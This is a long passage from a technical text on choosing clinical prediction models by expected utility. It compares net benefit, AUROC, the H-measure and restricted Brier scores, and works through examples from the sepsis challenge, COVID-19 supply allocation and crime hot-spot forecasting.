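With K and w fixed, net benefit depends only on the number of true positives. Flores and colleagues point out that it therefore ranks models in the same order as precision at K, the proportion of the K patients who have the disease, or recall at K, the proportion of all diseased patients who are among the K. The user can then rank the models without knowing the exact costs.

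For the surgeon with a 5% threshold, S is better than T when there are enough operating places, but a shortage can make T better. Suppose the surgeon can operate on only 100 of every 1,000 patients and picks them at random from those who test positive. Of the patients who test positive on S, 32% have the disease, so the surgeon finds 32 cases in 100 operations. Of those who test positive on T, 71% have it, so the surgeon finds 71.

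If there are more than 140 places, the surgeon using T runs out of patients who tested positive. The remaining places go to patients who tested negative, whose 12% risk is still above the surgeon's threshold.

| Places per 1,000 patients | Cases found with S | Cases found with T |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 32 | 71 |
| 300 | 97 | 119 |
| 500 | 161 | 142 |

S becomes the better test only when there are more than about 407 places.

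Precision and recall at K are appropriate only if at least K patients are worth treating. A surgeon with a threshold of 20% who uses T should operate only on the 140 patients who test positive. If there are 300 places, precision at 300 would describe a policy that includes 160 operations on patients with a 12% risk, which is below the surgeon's threshold. The surgeon should leave those 160 places empty and compare the tests by ordinary net benefit.

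### One threshold, two jobs

In a net benefit calculation, the threshold t determines both which patients count as positive and how much weight a false positive gets. Using one number for both makes sense if the predicted probabilities are right. If they aren't, a user might do better to keep the weight based on t but classify patients with a different threshold.

Assel and colleagues' table shows how much this matters. They took a calibrated model with an AUROC of about 0.75 in a population with 20% prevalence, and shifted all its predictions up or down by a constant on the log-odds scale. The table gives the net benefit of each version at a 10% threshold. The last column gives the threshold on the shifted predictions that would select the same patients as 10% does on the calibrated ones.

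| Version | Net benefit at 10% | Threshold that restores 0.1236 |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.1236 | 10% |
| Overestimates risk | 0.1160 | 23.2% |
| Underestimates risk | 0.0986 | 3.9% |
| Severely underestimates risk | 0.0372 | 1.5% |

Treating everyone has a net benefit of 0.1111, so doctors who trusted either of the last two versions would do worse than if they had no model. But all four versions rank patients the same way, and a user who knew about the shift could get the full net benefit of 0.1236 from any of them.

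Expected cost is an alternative measure that separates the two roles. The analyst sets the costs of the two errors, then finds the threshold that minimizes the total cost. With a missed cancer counted as nine times as costly as unnecessary advanced surgery, Van Calster and colleagues found that this threshold was 6% for ADNEX, rather than 10%, because the model underestimated risk. Measured in unnecessary advanced surgeries, the cost per woman was 0.35 at 6%, and the counts above give 0.38 at 10%. The gain at 6% is probably slightly exaggerated, because the threshold was chosen and evaluated on the same women.

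As with recalibration, the analyst should score the version of the model that doctors will use. Net benefit is the right measure if they will apply a guideline's 10% threshold to the model's own probabilities. If the hospital sets a different threshold to correct for miscalibration, each false positive should still be weighted at 1/9 of a true positive.

### Patients who value outcomes differently

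Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit relies on the assumption that the benefits and harms of treatment do not vary importantly between patients, apart from differences in preference. If an operation is more dangerous for a frail patient than for a healthy one, a single threshold for both will be wrong for at least one of them.

Flores and colleagues argue that differences in preferences also make an average of net benefit over several thresholds hard to interpret. Two men may agree on how bad it is to die of prostate cancer but disagree about the side effects of treatment. The man who minds the side effects more has a higher threshold and gains less from treatment if he has cancer. But net benefit gives a true positive a value of 1 at every threshold, so one unit of it is worth less to him than to the other man. This doesn't affect a comparison of models at one threshold.

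When the groups are identifiable, the analyst can do the calculation separately for each. If half the patients have a threshold of 5% and the other half 40%, the first half should get S and the second half T, provided each test performs equally well in both groups.

### Doctors who ignore the model

Net benefit is calculated as if doctors always followed the threshold. In practice they may overrule a model they distrust or don't understand. If doctors ignore the model for a random share of patients and treat none of them, its net benefit falls by that share. At a 5% threshold, S would lose its advantage over T if doctors followed S less than 58% as often as they followed T.

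Doctors don't overrule models at random, however. They may have information about the patient that the model lacks, in which case overruling it could improve the results. Historical predictions and outcomes can't show whether it does. To find out, a hospital would have to record what doctors decide with the model's advice, and preferably compare their decisions with those of doctors who don't have it.

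### The price of collecting the data

Basic net benefit ignores the cost of making predictions, but a model may need a blood test, a scan or a nurse's time. Liu and colleagues subtract the cost of testing from the expected utility of using a model. At a 5% threshold, S has a net benefit 0.011 higher than that of operating on everyone, so it takes about 90 tests to gain the equivalent of one true positive. The surgeon has to judge whether that gain is worth the testing. For ADNEX at 10%, the same gain requires assessing about 69 women.

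Liu and colleagues also calculate the range of prevalence over which a test is worth using. With the surgeon's utilities, and if testing itself doesn't lower utility, S is better than both default policies when between 2.7% and 34.5% of patients have the disease. If each test lowers utility by 0.002, one-twentieth of the harm of an unnecessary operation, the range narrows to between 3.0% and 31.0%.

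### Small differences in net benefit

Differences in net benefit are often small, and a few missed cases can account for most of the uncertainty. Net benefit is an average in which each true positive counts 1, each false positive counts −t/(1 − t), and every other case counts 0, so the paired method for average scores applies. For ADNEX at t = 10%, the gain over giving everyone advanced surgery is 0.014, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.025. Nearly all of the width comes from the 20 missed cancers, because each counts nine times as much as a woman spared unnecessary surgery.

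Even the true probabilities may not have the highest net benefit in a particular sample, because another way of classifying the cases can agree better with the outcomes by chance (*Interpreting relative utility for probabilistic predictions*, 2026). Relative utility is a model's gain over the better default policy, divided by the gain from perfect predictions. For ADNEX at a 10% threshold, it is about 25%. A model that gives everyone their true probability can still have a relative utility of zero if all those probabilities are on the same side of the threshold, because the predictions then can't change anyone's treatment.

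Analysts who score a model on the data used to build it will also overestimate its net benefit. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* (Vickers, Cronin and colleagues, 2008) tested corrections for this in simulations and found that repeated tenfold cross-validation worked best. In this method, the analyst divides the cases into ten parts, predicts each part with a model built on the other nine, and repeats the process with new divisions.

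Statisticians disagree about how much weight to give uncertainty when choosing a model. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for performance measures where possible, but make an exception for clinical utility because of this debate. Opponents of relying on intervals argue that a hospital that must choose between two equally expensive models today does best on average to take the one with the higher estimated net benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Intervals matter more when the hospital could wait for more data, or when replacing its current model would be expensive. It might then reasonably keep its current model until the evidence for the other is stronger.

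## Computing expected utility when the costs are uncertain

The surgeon choosing between tests S and T could say how bad a missed case was compared with an unnecessary operation. A developer choosing one model for many hospitals often can't, because the future users disagree or nobody has asked them. The developer can still compute expected utility by treating the costs themselves as uncertain:

1. List the sets of utilities that users might have, and give each set a probability.
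2. For each set, work out what a user with those utilities would do in every case, given the model's predictions.
3. Average the utility of those decisions over cases with known outcomes.
4. Average the results over the sets of utilities, weighting each set by its probability.

For a model M and N cases, the formula is

Expected utility of M = ∫ [ (1/N) Σ u(aᵢ, yᵢ) ] p(U) dU

Here p(U) is the probability density of the utilities U, and aᵢ is the action that looks best in case i to a user who has those utilities and believes the model. The term u(aᵢ, yᵢ) is the utility of that action when the outcome is yᵢ.

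The calculation assumes that users will know their utilities when they act, even though the developer doesn't know them now. A user who is still unsure then needs only one threshold, computed from the average harm of an unnecessary treatment and the average benefit of a necessary one.

### The distribution can pick the winner

Suppose only the cost ratio is uncertain, and doctors treat the patients who test positive. The table gives the average regret of S and T for three ranges of cost ratios, assuming every value in a range is equally likely.

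| Range of cost ratios | Average regret of S | Average regret of T | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% to 20% | 0.059 | 0.093 | S |
| 5% to 40% | 0.098 | 0.087 | T |
| 0 to 100% | 0.205 | 0.070 | T |

Each test makes the same errors in every row. Its regret is linear in the cost ratio, so its average regret equals its regret at the mean cost ratio, which is 12.5%, 22.5% or 50% here. The two lines cross at 20%, so S has the lower expected regret under any distribution with a mean below 20%. If the range starts at 5%, T has the lower expected regret once the upper limit passes 35%. Clinicians can disagree that widely, and gave thresholds from 5% to 40% for ADNEX.

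The shape of the distribution also matters when users adjust their decisions to their costs. If doctors ignore a test whenever treating everyone or no one would be better, T becomes the better choice at an upper limit of about 32%.

Averaging also doesn't show how much users would gain from a choice of tests. In the range from 5% to 40%, the average regret is 0.087 if everyone gets T, but 0.072 if users below 20% get S and the rest get T. The developer may therefore do better to offer both tests than to refine the distribution.

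### An early calculation for heart disease

Gregory Cooper and Shyam Visweswaran described this method in 2005 and applied it to diagnosing coronary artery disease. They assigned a utility of 1 to correctly telling a patient they were healthy and 0 to missing the disease. The utilities of a false alarm and of a correct diagnosis of disease were uncertain. Cooper and Visweswaran assumed only that a false alarm was better than a correct diagnosis of disease, since the patient is then healthy. They considered utilities in steps of 0.01 and gave the same probability to each of the 5,050 pairs that fit this assumption.

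They trained a neural network and a simple Bayes model on 210 patients and tested both on another 93. The Bayes model treats a patient's characteristics as independent of one another within each diagnosis.

| | Simple Bayes | Neural network | Perfect predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.6455 | 0.6178 | 0.6814 |
| AUROC | 0.937 | 0.871 | 1 |

The 95% interval for the difference in expected utility, −0.080 to 0.135, includes zero. It is probably wider than necessary. Perfect predictions can't do worse than the network on the same patients, yet the interval for their advantage over it extends down to −0.043. Cooper and Visweswaran therefore seem to have resampled the patients separately for each model instead of comparing the models case by case.

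The network did not beat simple Bayes on the test data at any setting of the utilities. Simple Bayes's lead ranged from zero to 0.076, so any distribution over these utilities would have favoured it or left a tie. The only remaining doubt was whether the result would hold for new patients.

Giving every pair of utilities the same probability may look neutral, but it amounts to choosing a familiar measure. Let H be the harm of a false alarm and B the benefit of detecting the disease. The assumption about the two uncertain utilities means that H + B is less than 1. If all such pairs are equally likely, the cost ratio H/(H + B) is uniform between 0 and 1, and it is independent of H + B, which averages 2/3. Average regret over all cost ratios is half the Brier score, so

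Expected utility of perfect predictions − expected utility of M = (2/3) × (Brier score / 2) = Brier score / 3

This method ranks models as the Brier score does, apart from the effect of rounding the utilities to steps of 0.01. The published figures imply Brier scores of about 0.11 for simple Bayes and 0.19 for the network.

### What stays the same when the cost ratio changes

A cost ratio gives the relative cost of two errors but not how large either cost is. Suppose one doctor has a cost ratio of 5% and another has 40%, and the developer gives them equal weight. Which model has the higher expected utility then depends on which cost the developer assumes is the same for both doctors.

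| Assumed to equal 1 for both doctors | Average cost of S | Average cost of T |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the costs of the two errors | 0.098 | 0.087 |
| Cost of a missed case | 0.154 | 0.114 |
| Cost of an unnecessary operation | 0.503 | 1.065 |

In the last row, a missed case costs 19 for the first doctor and 1.5 for the second, so the first doctor's preference for S decides the result.

*Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives the general rule that the weight on each cost ratio should be its probability multiplied by the average stakes at that ratio. If the stakes are unrelated to the cost ratio, the probabilities alone can serve as the weights.

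Flores and colleagues justify averaging regret, as in the first row, with a 1922 model of costs. Treatment has a cost C whether or not the patient is ill, and untreated illness has a loss L that is the same for everyone. Setting L to 1 makes the cost ratio c equal to C. An unnecessary treatment then costs c, and a missed case costs 1 − c more than treating the patient would have. This model fits patients who agree about how bad the disease is but disagree about how bad the side effects of treatment are. They acknowledge that averages over different cost ratios no longer have this clear meaning if treatment costs depend on whether the patient is ill, or if the loss from untreated illness varies.

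### AUROC and the H-measure

AUROC averages a calibrated model's regret over cost ratios set by the model's own predictions. Hand objected that using AUROC therefore means judging each model by a different standard. He compared this to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from the numbers alone.

For example, tests S and T both have an AUROC of 0.725 because each has an average regret of 0.088, but the two averages cover different users.

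| | Cost ratios included | Weight on each | Regret at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2.4% and 32% | 41% and 59% | 0.020 and 0.136 |
| T | 12% and 71% | 86% and 14% | 0.093 and 0.057 |

The tie therefore doesn't mean that the tests are equally good for any particular group of users.

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses the same distribution of cost ratios for every model. The default is the Beta(2, 2) distribution, with density 6c(1 − c), which peaks at 50% and falls to zero at both ends. Hand preferred this to a uniform distribution because few problems make extreme cost ratios as plausible as moderate ones. The measure is

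H = 1 − L / L_max

where L is the model's average regret with the best possible threshold at each cost ratio. L_max is the average regret of someone who has no useful model and chooses the better of treating everyone and treating no one. H is 0 for a useless model and 1 for a perfect one. Because it assumes the best thresholds, it ignores miscalibration, so it suits users who will recalibrate the model or choose a threshold from their own data.

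The H-measure is 0.10 for S and 0.29 for T. It ranks T higher because the default distribution puts only about 10% of its weight on cost ratios below 20%, where S is better. This ranking is wrong for the surgeon in the lymph node example. Hand recommended that researchers who know something about the costs use their own distribution, and also report the result under the default so that others can compare results.

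Hand found that AUROC and H ranked two logistic regressions differently on a small set of bank customers. One used personal details such as age and number of children, and the other used financial details such as mortgage balance. The first had the lower AUROC, 0.567 against 0.591, but the higher H, 0.038 against 0.035. Hand gave no intervals for these small differences, so the example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but not which model was better.

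Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the objection depends on assuming that users choose the best threshold for their costs. Suppose instead that every cost ratio is equally likely, and that the user sets the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen case, regardless of cost. If an error costs 1 when both kinds are equally bad, the expected loss is

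2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC) + (π² + (1 − π)²) / 2

where π is the prevalence. The distribution of costs is now the same for every model, and at a given prevalence a higher AUROC always means a lower expected loss.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it assumes an unusual user, one who chooses thresholds at random. At a prevalence of 20%, the expected loss is 0.34 even for a model that ranks every case correctly, because most random thresholds are poor, compared with 0.50 for a model that can't rank cases at all. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, accepted that this use of AUROC is coherent but argued that it is seldom appropriate. In a screening programme, it would mean assuming that staff are as likely to examine almost everyone as hardly anyone.

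Flach and colleagues also pointed out that the H-measure is close to an existing measure, the area under Drummond and Holte's cost curve. That area gives equal weight to every value of w, the number that combines the cost ratio and the prevalence. They saw no stronger justification for the H-measure's Beta(2, 2) distribution than for equal weights. Hand had already called the choice arbitrary, but he preferred an arbitrary distribution that is the same for all models to one that changes with the model.

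*A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, a 2012 paper by Hand and Anagnostopoulos, proposed a new default that peaks at the prevalence. For the ADNEX data, that peak would be at 49%, above every threshold the clinicians considered reasonable. Neither default can replace information about the users.

A later paper by Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri (2012) offers a practical approach to the dispute. The analyst first asks what users will know about their costs and how they will set their thresholds, then compares the models' expected losses under those conditions. Under this approach, AUROC is rarely the right measure for doctors who decide about each patient separately and know their own threshold.

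### Does the Brier score measure clinical usefulness?

Assel and colleagues argued that the Brier score doesn't measure clinical utility, because it ranked T above S even when missing the disease was far worse than treating a healthy patient. They found a similar pattern in a published study of definitions for diagnosing Zika infection, where a definition with 81% sensitivity and 58% specificity had a much worse Brier score than one with 29% sensitivity and 97% specificity. In their own example, treating no one had a better Brier score (0.20) than treating everyone (0.80), although treating everyone made more sense for a dangerous but easily cured disease.

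They objected only to using the Brier score to decide whether doctors should adopt a model or which of two models to adopt. They had used the score themselves in the early stages of building models, and they left open whether a version that took costs into account might work better.

Flores and colleagues replied with such a version. They agree that the ordinary Brier score gives weight to cost ratios that no clinician would consider plausible, and they restrict the average to a range from a to b that experts choose. The calculation needs no integration. Replace any prediction below a with a and any above b with b, and call the result p′. Do the same to the outcomes, which turns 0 into a and 1 into b, and call the result y′. Then

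Average regret from a to b = [average of (y − p′)² − average of (y − y′)²] / (2(b − a))

The main text of their paper omits the 2, but their proof includes it. The formula can be checked on a case where the prediction is 70%, the event does not happen, and the range is 5% to 20%. The prediction becomes 20%, and the formula gives (0.20² − 0.05²) / 0.30 = 0.125. This equals the average cost ratio in the range, which is correct because every user in the range acts and loses c.

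The next table applies the formula to Assel and colleagues' example, with each test result treated as certain.

| Policy | Ordinary Brier score | Average regret, 5% to 20% | Net benefit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test S | 0.41 | 0.059 | 0.169 |
| Test T | 0.14 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Treat everyone | 0.80 | 0.100 | 0.158 |
| Treat no one | 0.20 | 0.175 | 0 |

The restricted score and net benefit both rank S first and treating no one last. They differ only in how they order T and treating everyone, because treating everyone is a good policy at 5% and a poor one at 20%.

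The restricted range also deals with another of Assel and colleagues' objections. The ordinary Brier score preferred a model that underestimated risk to one that overestimated it, although overestimating is safer when missed cases are worse. Their published net benefits correspond to these regrets:

| Cost ratio | Overestimates risk | Underestimates risk |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.040 | 0.049 |
| 10% | 0.076 | 0.091 |
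| 20% | 0.126 | 0.127 |

The overestimating model has lower regret at all three cost ratios. Flores and colleagues' table gives the opposite order for the average from 5% to 20%, but their figures for these two models don't match the ones they set out to reproduce, although their figures for the two tests do.

The remaining dispute is mostly about what to do when decision curves cross within the plausible range of cost ratios. If one model is best throughout that range, the curves show it and no averaging is needed. If the curves cross, the analyst can let each user choose a model or average over users. Averaging is useful when everyone must use the same model, but it requires a judgment about how common each cost ratio is.

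### Choosing the range and the weights

Flores and colleagues tested their scores on models that predict breast cancer. The preventive drug tamoxifen is worth taking when a woman's risk is high enough, but recommended thresholds range from 1.66% to 3%. They compared ordinary XGBoost with their own version, modified to focus on a threshold of 2%.

| Measure (lower is better) | Ordinary XGBoost | Modified XGBoost |
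|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0263 | 0.0415 |
| Log loss | 0.155 | 0.193 |
| Restricted Brier score | 0.000662 | 0.000545 |
| Restricted log loss | 0.0153 | 0.0123 |

The modified XGBoost scores much worse than the ordinary version over the full range of cost ratios, but about 20% better in the range that matters for this drug. Two logistic regressions scored the same as ordinary XGBoost in that narrower range, so the modified version beat them too. Flores and colleagues report that it stays ahead when the range is changed moderately. They give no uncertainty intervals for the scores, so the size of its advantage is uncertain.

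The restricted scores are proper but not strictly proper. If decision thresholds range from 5% to 20%, a prediction of 1% scores the same as one of 4%, because no user in that range would act on either. A model chosen using these scores may therefore perform poorly for users whose costs later move their thresholds outside the range.

The restricted log loss spreads the weight evenly over the log-odds of the cost ratio, which gives more weight to the low end of a range such as 5% to 40%. The mean cost ratio falls from 22.5% to 18.1%. If doctors follow the test results, this reverses the choice between S and T, because S now has the lower average regret (0.081 against 0.089). An analyst who knows only the two limits has no obvious reason to prefer one set of weights, so the choice between S and T in this range is a matter of judgement.

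Experts can use a Beta distribution to show which cost ratios they think are most likely, but Flores and colleagues doubt that experts can say how widely the values spread. Comparing tests only at the most likely value can also be misleading. A Beta(2, 8) distribution peaks at 12.5%, where S has much lower regret than T. But its mean is 20%, so the two tests have the same average regret if doctors follow the results.

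Prevalence may be uncertain too. S has lower regret than T whenever the prevalence is higher than the cost ratio. If the cost ratio is 10% and clinics have prevalences spread evenly from 5% to 20%, S is better on average. If their prevalences run from 2% to 12%, T is better.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) averages performance over a range of prevalences in this way. To imitate a clinic with prevalence π using data with prevalence π₀, the analyst multiplies the weight of each patient with the disease by π/π₀ and of each patient without it by (1 − π)/(1 − π₀), then adjusts the predicted probabilities to the new prevalence. The method assumes that the mix of patients with the disease is the same at every clinic, and so is the mix of patients without it. It would fail if, for example, one clinic saw the disease at a much earlier stage.

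### Which measures researchers use

Flores and colleagues sort common measures by two questions: whether users decide about each case separately, and whether the analyst knows their threshold.

| | Each case decided separately | Fixed number of places |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold or number of places known | Net benefit, or accuracy if both errors are equally bad | Precision or recall at K |
| Threshold or number of places uncertain | Brier score or log loss, preferably restricted | AUROC |

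They argue that most real decisions belong in the bottom left cell, and that researchers rarely use the measures in it. Their evidence is their survey of 2,610 conference papers, which they had the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku read.

| Conference | Accuracy | AUROC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML (machine learning) | 55.8% | Second most common | 8.7% |
| FAccT (fairness and accountability) | 61.3% | Second most common | 2.9% |
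| CHIL (health) | 33.6% | 78.8% | 27.7% |

Fewer than 15% of the papers used the Brier score or log loss. A stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reread the papers that Haiku had identified as about yes-or-no classifiers and found the same pattern. People checked a handful of the papers and found the counts of accuracy and AUROC reliable, but whether a paper used precision and recall as measures in their own right was sometimes a matter of judgement.

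The survey is good evidence about which measures researchers report, but weaker evidence that they choose the wrong ones. Sonnet classified the vast majority of the decisions as separate, but Flores and colleagues left that result out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning. Many machine-learning papers also compare methods on standard datasets with no particular user in mind, so there is no correct cost ratio for them to use. The mismatch matters most when a hospital or company relies on those results to choose a model.

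### Guarantees for every user

In 2023, Kleinberg, Paes Leme, Schneider and Teng introduced U-calibration, which avoids choosing a distribution by giving a guarantee that covers every user. A sequence of forecasts has low U-calibration error if no user with utilities within fixed bounds would have done much better by acting on the best constant forecast. For yes-or-no decisions, this means following the forecasts is never much worse than treating everyone or treating no one. The guarantee can rule out a harmful model, but S and T both satisfy it when users act on the observed frequencies, so it gives no reason to prefer either one.

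An omnipredictor, a concept Gopalan and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a single model whose predictions each user can adapt to their own costs, with results nearly as good as those of the best model for those costs in a chosen class. A developer choosing within that class could give the omnipredictor to every user without estimating how common each cost ratio is. The guarantee doesn't cover models outside the class, so the developer would still have to compare the omnipredictor with any outside candidate over the plausible range of costs.

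## Building a utility score for a particular operation

The calculations so far put each case in one of four cells and give each cell a value, but some operations don't fit that table. An alarm for a dangerous infection is worth more several hours before the patient deteriorates than several hours after, and a ventilator sent to one state can't help a patient in another. An analyst can build a custom score for such operations:

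1. List the actions that users could take at each time or place.
2. Give each action a value for every way events could turn out.
3. Work out which actions follow from the model's predictions, and add up their values over past cases.
4. Do the same for a policy of never acting and for one with perfect foresight, and place the model on the scale between them.

Scaled score = (U_model − U_inactive) / (U_perfect − U_inactive)

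Here U is the total value from step 3 or 4. The inactive policy scores 0 and the perfect policy scores 1. A model that does more harm than good scores below 0.

### The 2019 sepsis challenge

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and delays in treatment are associated with more deaths. In 2019 the medical data repository PhysioNet and the conference Computing in Cardiology held a contest to predict sepsis. Each algorithm had to decide, for every hour of a patient's stay in intensive care, whether to raise an alarm. The organisers, Reyna, Josef and colleagues, describe the contest in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (2020). They published the records of 40,336 patients from two hospital systems, A and B, for teams to train on. For testing, they kept back other patients from A and B and all the patients from a third system, C.

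The organisers gave each hourly decision a value. For a patient who developed sepsis, the value depended on the time.

| Time relative to onset | Alarm | No alarm | Gain from an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12 hours before | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 |
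| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 |

For a patient who never developed sepsis, each hour of alarm cost 0.05 and each hour of silence cost nothing.

For a septic patient whose record covers this whole period, perfect decisions score 7.5 points in total and never raising an alarm scores −10, a difference of 17.5 points. An algorithm that starts its alarm six hours before onset and keeps it on scores 5 points, or 0.86 when scaled. One that starts at onset scores −2.67, or 0.42 when scaled. A two-by-two table of patients would count both alarms as true positives.

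### Rankings in three hospitals

The contest drew 853 entries from 104 teams. The organisers could score 430 of them, from 88 teams, and each of these teams nominated one algorithm for the final test. Reyna and colleagues then compared the algorithms' rankings by AUROC and by utility. The rank correlation was 0.79 at hospital A and 0.84 at B, but only 0.05 at C. They also checked how similar each ranking was from one hospital to another.

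| Hospitals compared | Correlation of AUROC rankings | Correlation of utility rankings |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| A and C | 0.94 | −0.03 |
| B and C | 0.95 | 0.01 |

With 88 algorithms, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation between about −0.21 and 0.21 in 95% of cases. Therefore, the three correlations near zero are consistent with no relationship.

*Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) lists the utility scores by hospital. The table shows the five official leaders and the organisers' example model.

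| Algorithm | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| Second | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| Third | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| Fourth | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| Fifth | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |
| Organisers' example | 0.220 | 0.099 | 0.044 |

By the contest's own values, hospital C would have done better with no alarms at all than with any of the five leaders.

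### Missing information or misplaced thresholds

Reyna and colleagues conclude that traditional measures don't necessarily capture clinical utility. The results at A and B support this, because the two rankings differed somewhat even though the teams had trained on data from those hospitals. But the results at C need a further explanation, since the AUROC ranking hardly changed there.

Unlike AUROC, utility depends on the threshold that turns an algorithm's risk scores into alarms. The teams had set their thresholds using patients from A and B. Plausibly, the algorithms' relative ability to order cases carried over to C, but their thresholds produced the wrong number of alarms there. The correlations show only that the algorithms' ranking by AUROC stayed roughly the same. They don't prove this explanation or show that AUROC stayed high at C.

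One entry gives more direct evidence. Nirgudkar and Ding (2020), in *Early Detection of Sepsis using Ensemblers*, report these results for their algorithm.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.579 | 0.621 | 0.626 |
| Accuracy | 0.929 | 0.928 | 0.765 |
| Utility | 0.274 | 0.233 | −0.246 |

AUROC was slightly higher at hospital C than at the other two, yet accuracy fell by 16 percentage points. Sepsis is present or imminent in only a small share of patient-hours, so missed cases can't account for most of that fall. The algorithm must have raised many more false alarms at C. But this was one fairly weak entry out of 88, and others may have failed differently.

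Reyna and Clifford's results from combining the algorithms are consistent with this. At A and B, their combined model raised an alarm when at least half of its component algorithms did. At C, it required all but one to agree, and it did modestly better than the individual algorithms. A stricter rule would help if the algorithms were raising too many alarms. But combining algorithms can help for other reasons, and it also improved the results at A and B.

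AUROC can be an unreliable guide to utility even when each model's threshold is well chosen. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) examines sepsis alerts using records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight New York hospitals. It finds that when staff can respond to only a limited number of alerts, an algorithm with a higher AUROC can produce worse results even if each algorithm uses its best threshold.

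Both explanations probably apply to the challenge, but the published results don't show how much each contributed at C. The organisers could find out by using some of C's patients to choose a new threshold for each algorithm, then recomputing utility on the rest, since each entry reported a numerical risk as well as an alarm. Outsiders can't run this test because C's records aren't public. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) could compare only A and B, and found no drop in performance between them for well-tuned models. Reyna and Clifford also warn that C's patients or clinical practices may differ so much that no algorithm trained elsewhere could be expected to work there.

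### Sending supplies where patients need them

In an epidemic, the value of sending supplies to one place depends on how much other places need them. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, score forecasts by how well an official could use them to divide K units of a medical resource between regions. The official chooses the amounts xᵢ that minimise expected unmet need according to the forecast. Once the actual needs yᵢ are known, the score is

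Allocation score = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ) − max(0, Σ yᵢ − K)

The first term is total unmet need, and the second is the part of it that was unavoidable because there were too few units. The best possible score is zero.

An extra unit is useful in a region only if need there exceeds the amount already sent. The official should therefore divide the supply so that the predicted probability of a shortage is the same everywhere. If the probability were higher in one region, moving a unit there from another would reduce expected unmet need.

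Suppose a forecast gives need in two regions as exponential distributions with means of 1 and 4. With 10 units, the official sends 2 to the first region and 8 to the second, which leaves each with a 13.5% chance of a shortage. If actual needs turn out to be 1 and 10, the second region is short by 2. Total need was 11, so a shortage of 1 was unavoidable. The allocation score counts only the avoidable part, which is also 1. A forecast with means of 2 and 8 leads to the same division and gets the same score. Most accuracy measures would score these two forecasts differently, but the official only has to know the relative sizes of the regions' needs to divide a fixed supply.

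The score is proper, because a forecaster who reports the true distribution gives the official the best possible allocation on average.

Gerding and colleagues applied the score to forecasts of US hospital admissions for COVID-19 during the Omicron wave, with a hypothetical supply of 15,000 units. They compared it with the weighted interval score, an approximation to CRPS, averaged over states. The next table shows some of the two-week-ahead forecasts for January 3, 2022. Lower scores are better in both columns.

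| Forecast | Allocation score | Weighted interval score |
|---|---|---|
| CU-select | 669 | 133 |
| Allocation by population | 865 | — |
| Forecast hub's ensemble | 873 | 159 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 995 | 91 |
| JHUAPL-Bucky | 1,358 | 102 |

JHUAPL-Bucky ranked second of ten models on the weighted interval score but eighth on allocation. Its forecasts were closer to actual admissions in many states, but allocating by them would have sent too much to Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select's forecasts were generally too low, but they better indicated which states would need the most.

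The two scores disagreed unusually strongly on that date. Their rank correlation was about 0.33, compared with about 0.83 for the nine models' averages over 13 weeks. The ensemble had the best average allocation score, 389, and was the only forecast to score better than dividing the supply in proportion to population, which scored 464. Gerding and colleagues give no intervals for these averages, and some of the smaller gaps may be noise.

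The size of the supply also matters. If it is far too small or more than sufficient, most ways of dividing it do about equally well. When the supply is uncertain, Gerding and colleagues average the score over a range of supply sizes (K). CU-select stayed first for January 3 under both sets of weights they tried, but USC-SI_kJalpha fell from third to seventh among the models when every supply from 200 to 60,000 had equal weight.

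The exercise did not reconstruct any real allocation. It treated each admission as one unit of need, ignored fairness between states, and assumed that supplies would not change how many people fell ill, so it does not apply to vaccines. The forecasters also didn't know they would be scored this way. They had submitted only 23 points of each distribution, so Gerding and colleagues had to fill in the rest, and they acknowledge that doing this afterwards makes the score improper. They recommend that forecasting hubs announce the score in advance and collect proposed allocations directly.

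### Two scores for crime forecasts

Two scores for the same operation can also disagree. In a 2017 contest to forecast crime hot spots in Portland, Oregon, the US National Institute of Justice used two indices:

Prediction accuracy index = (n/N) / (a/A)

Prediction efficiency index = n / n*

Here n is the number of crimes in the area a forecaster marks, N is the number in the whole city, a and A are the sizes of those two areas, and n* is the largest number of crimes that any marked area of size a could have contained.

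Suppose a city of 100 square miles has 200 burglaries in a month, and two forecasters mark areas of different sizes.

| | Forecaster 1 | Forecaster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Area marked, square miles | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Burglaries captured | 4 | 9 |
| Most that area could capture | 16 | 27 |
| Accuracy index | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Efficiency index | 0.25 | 0.33 |

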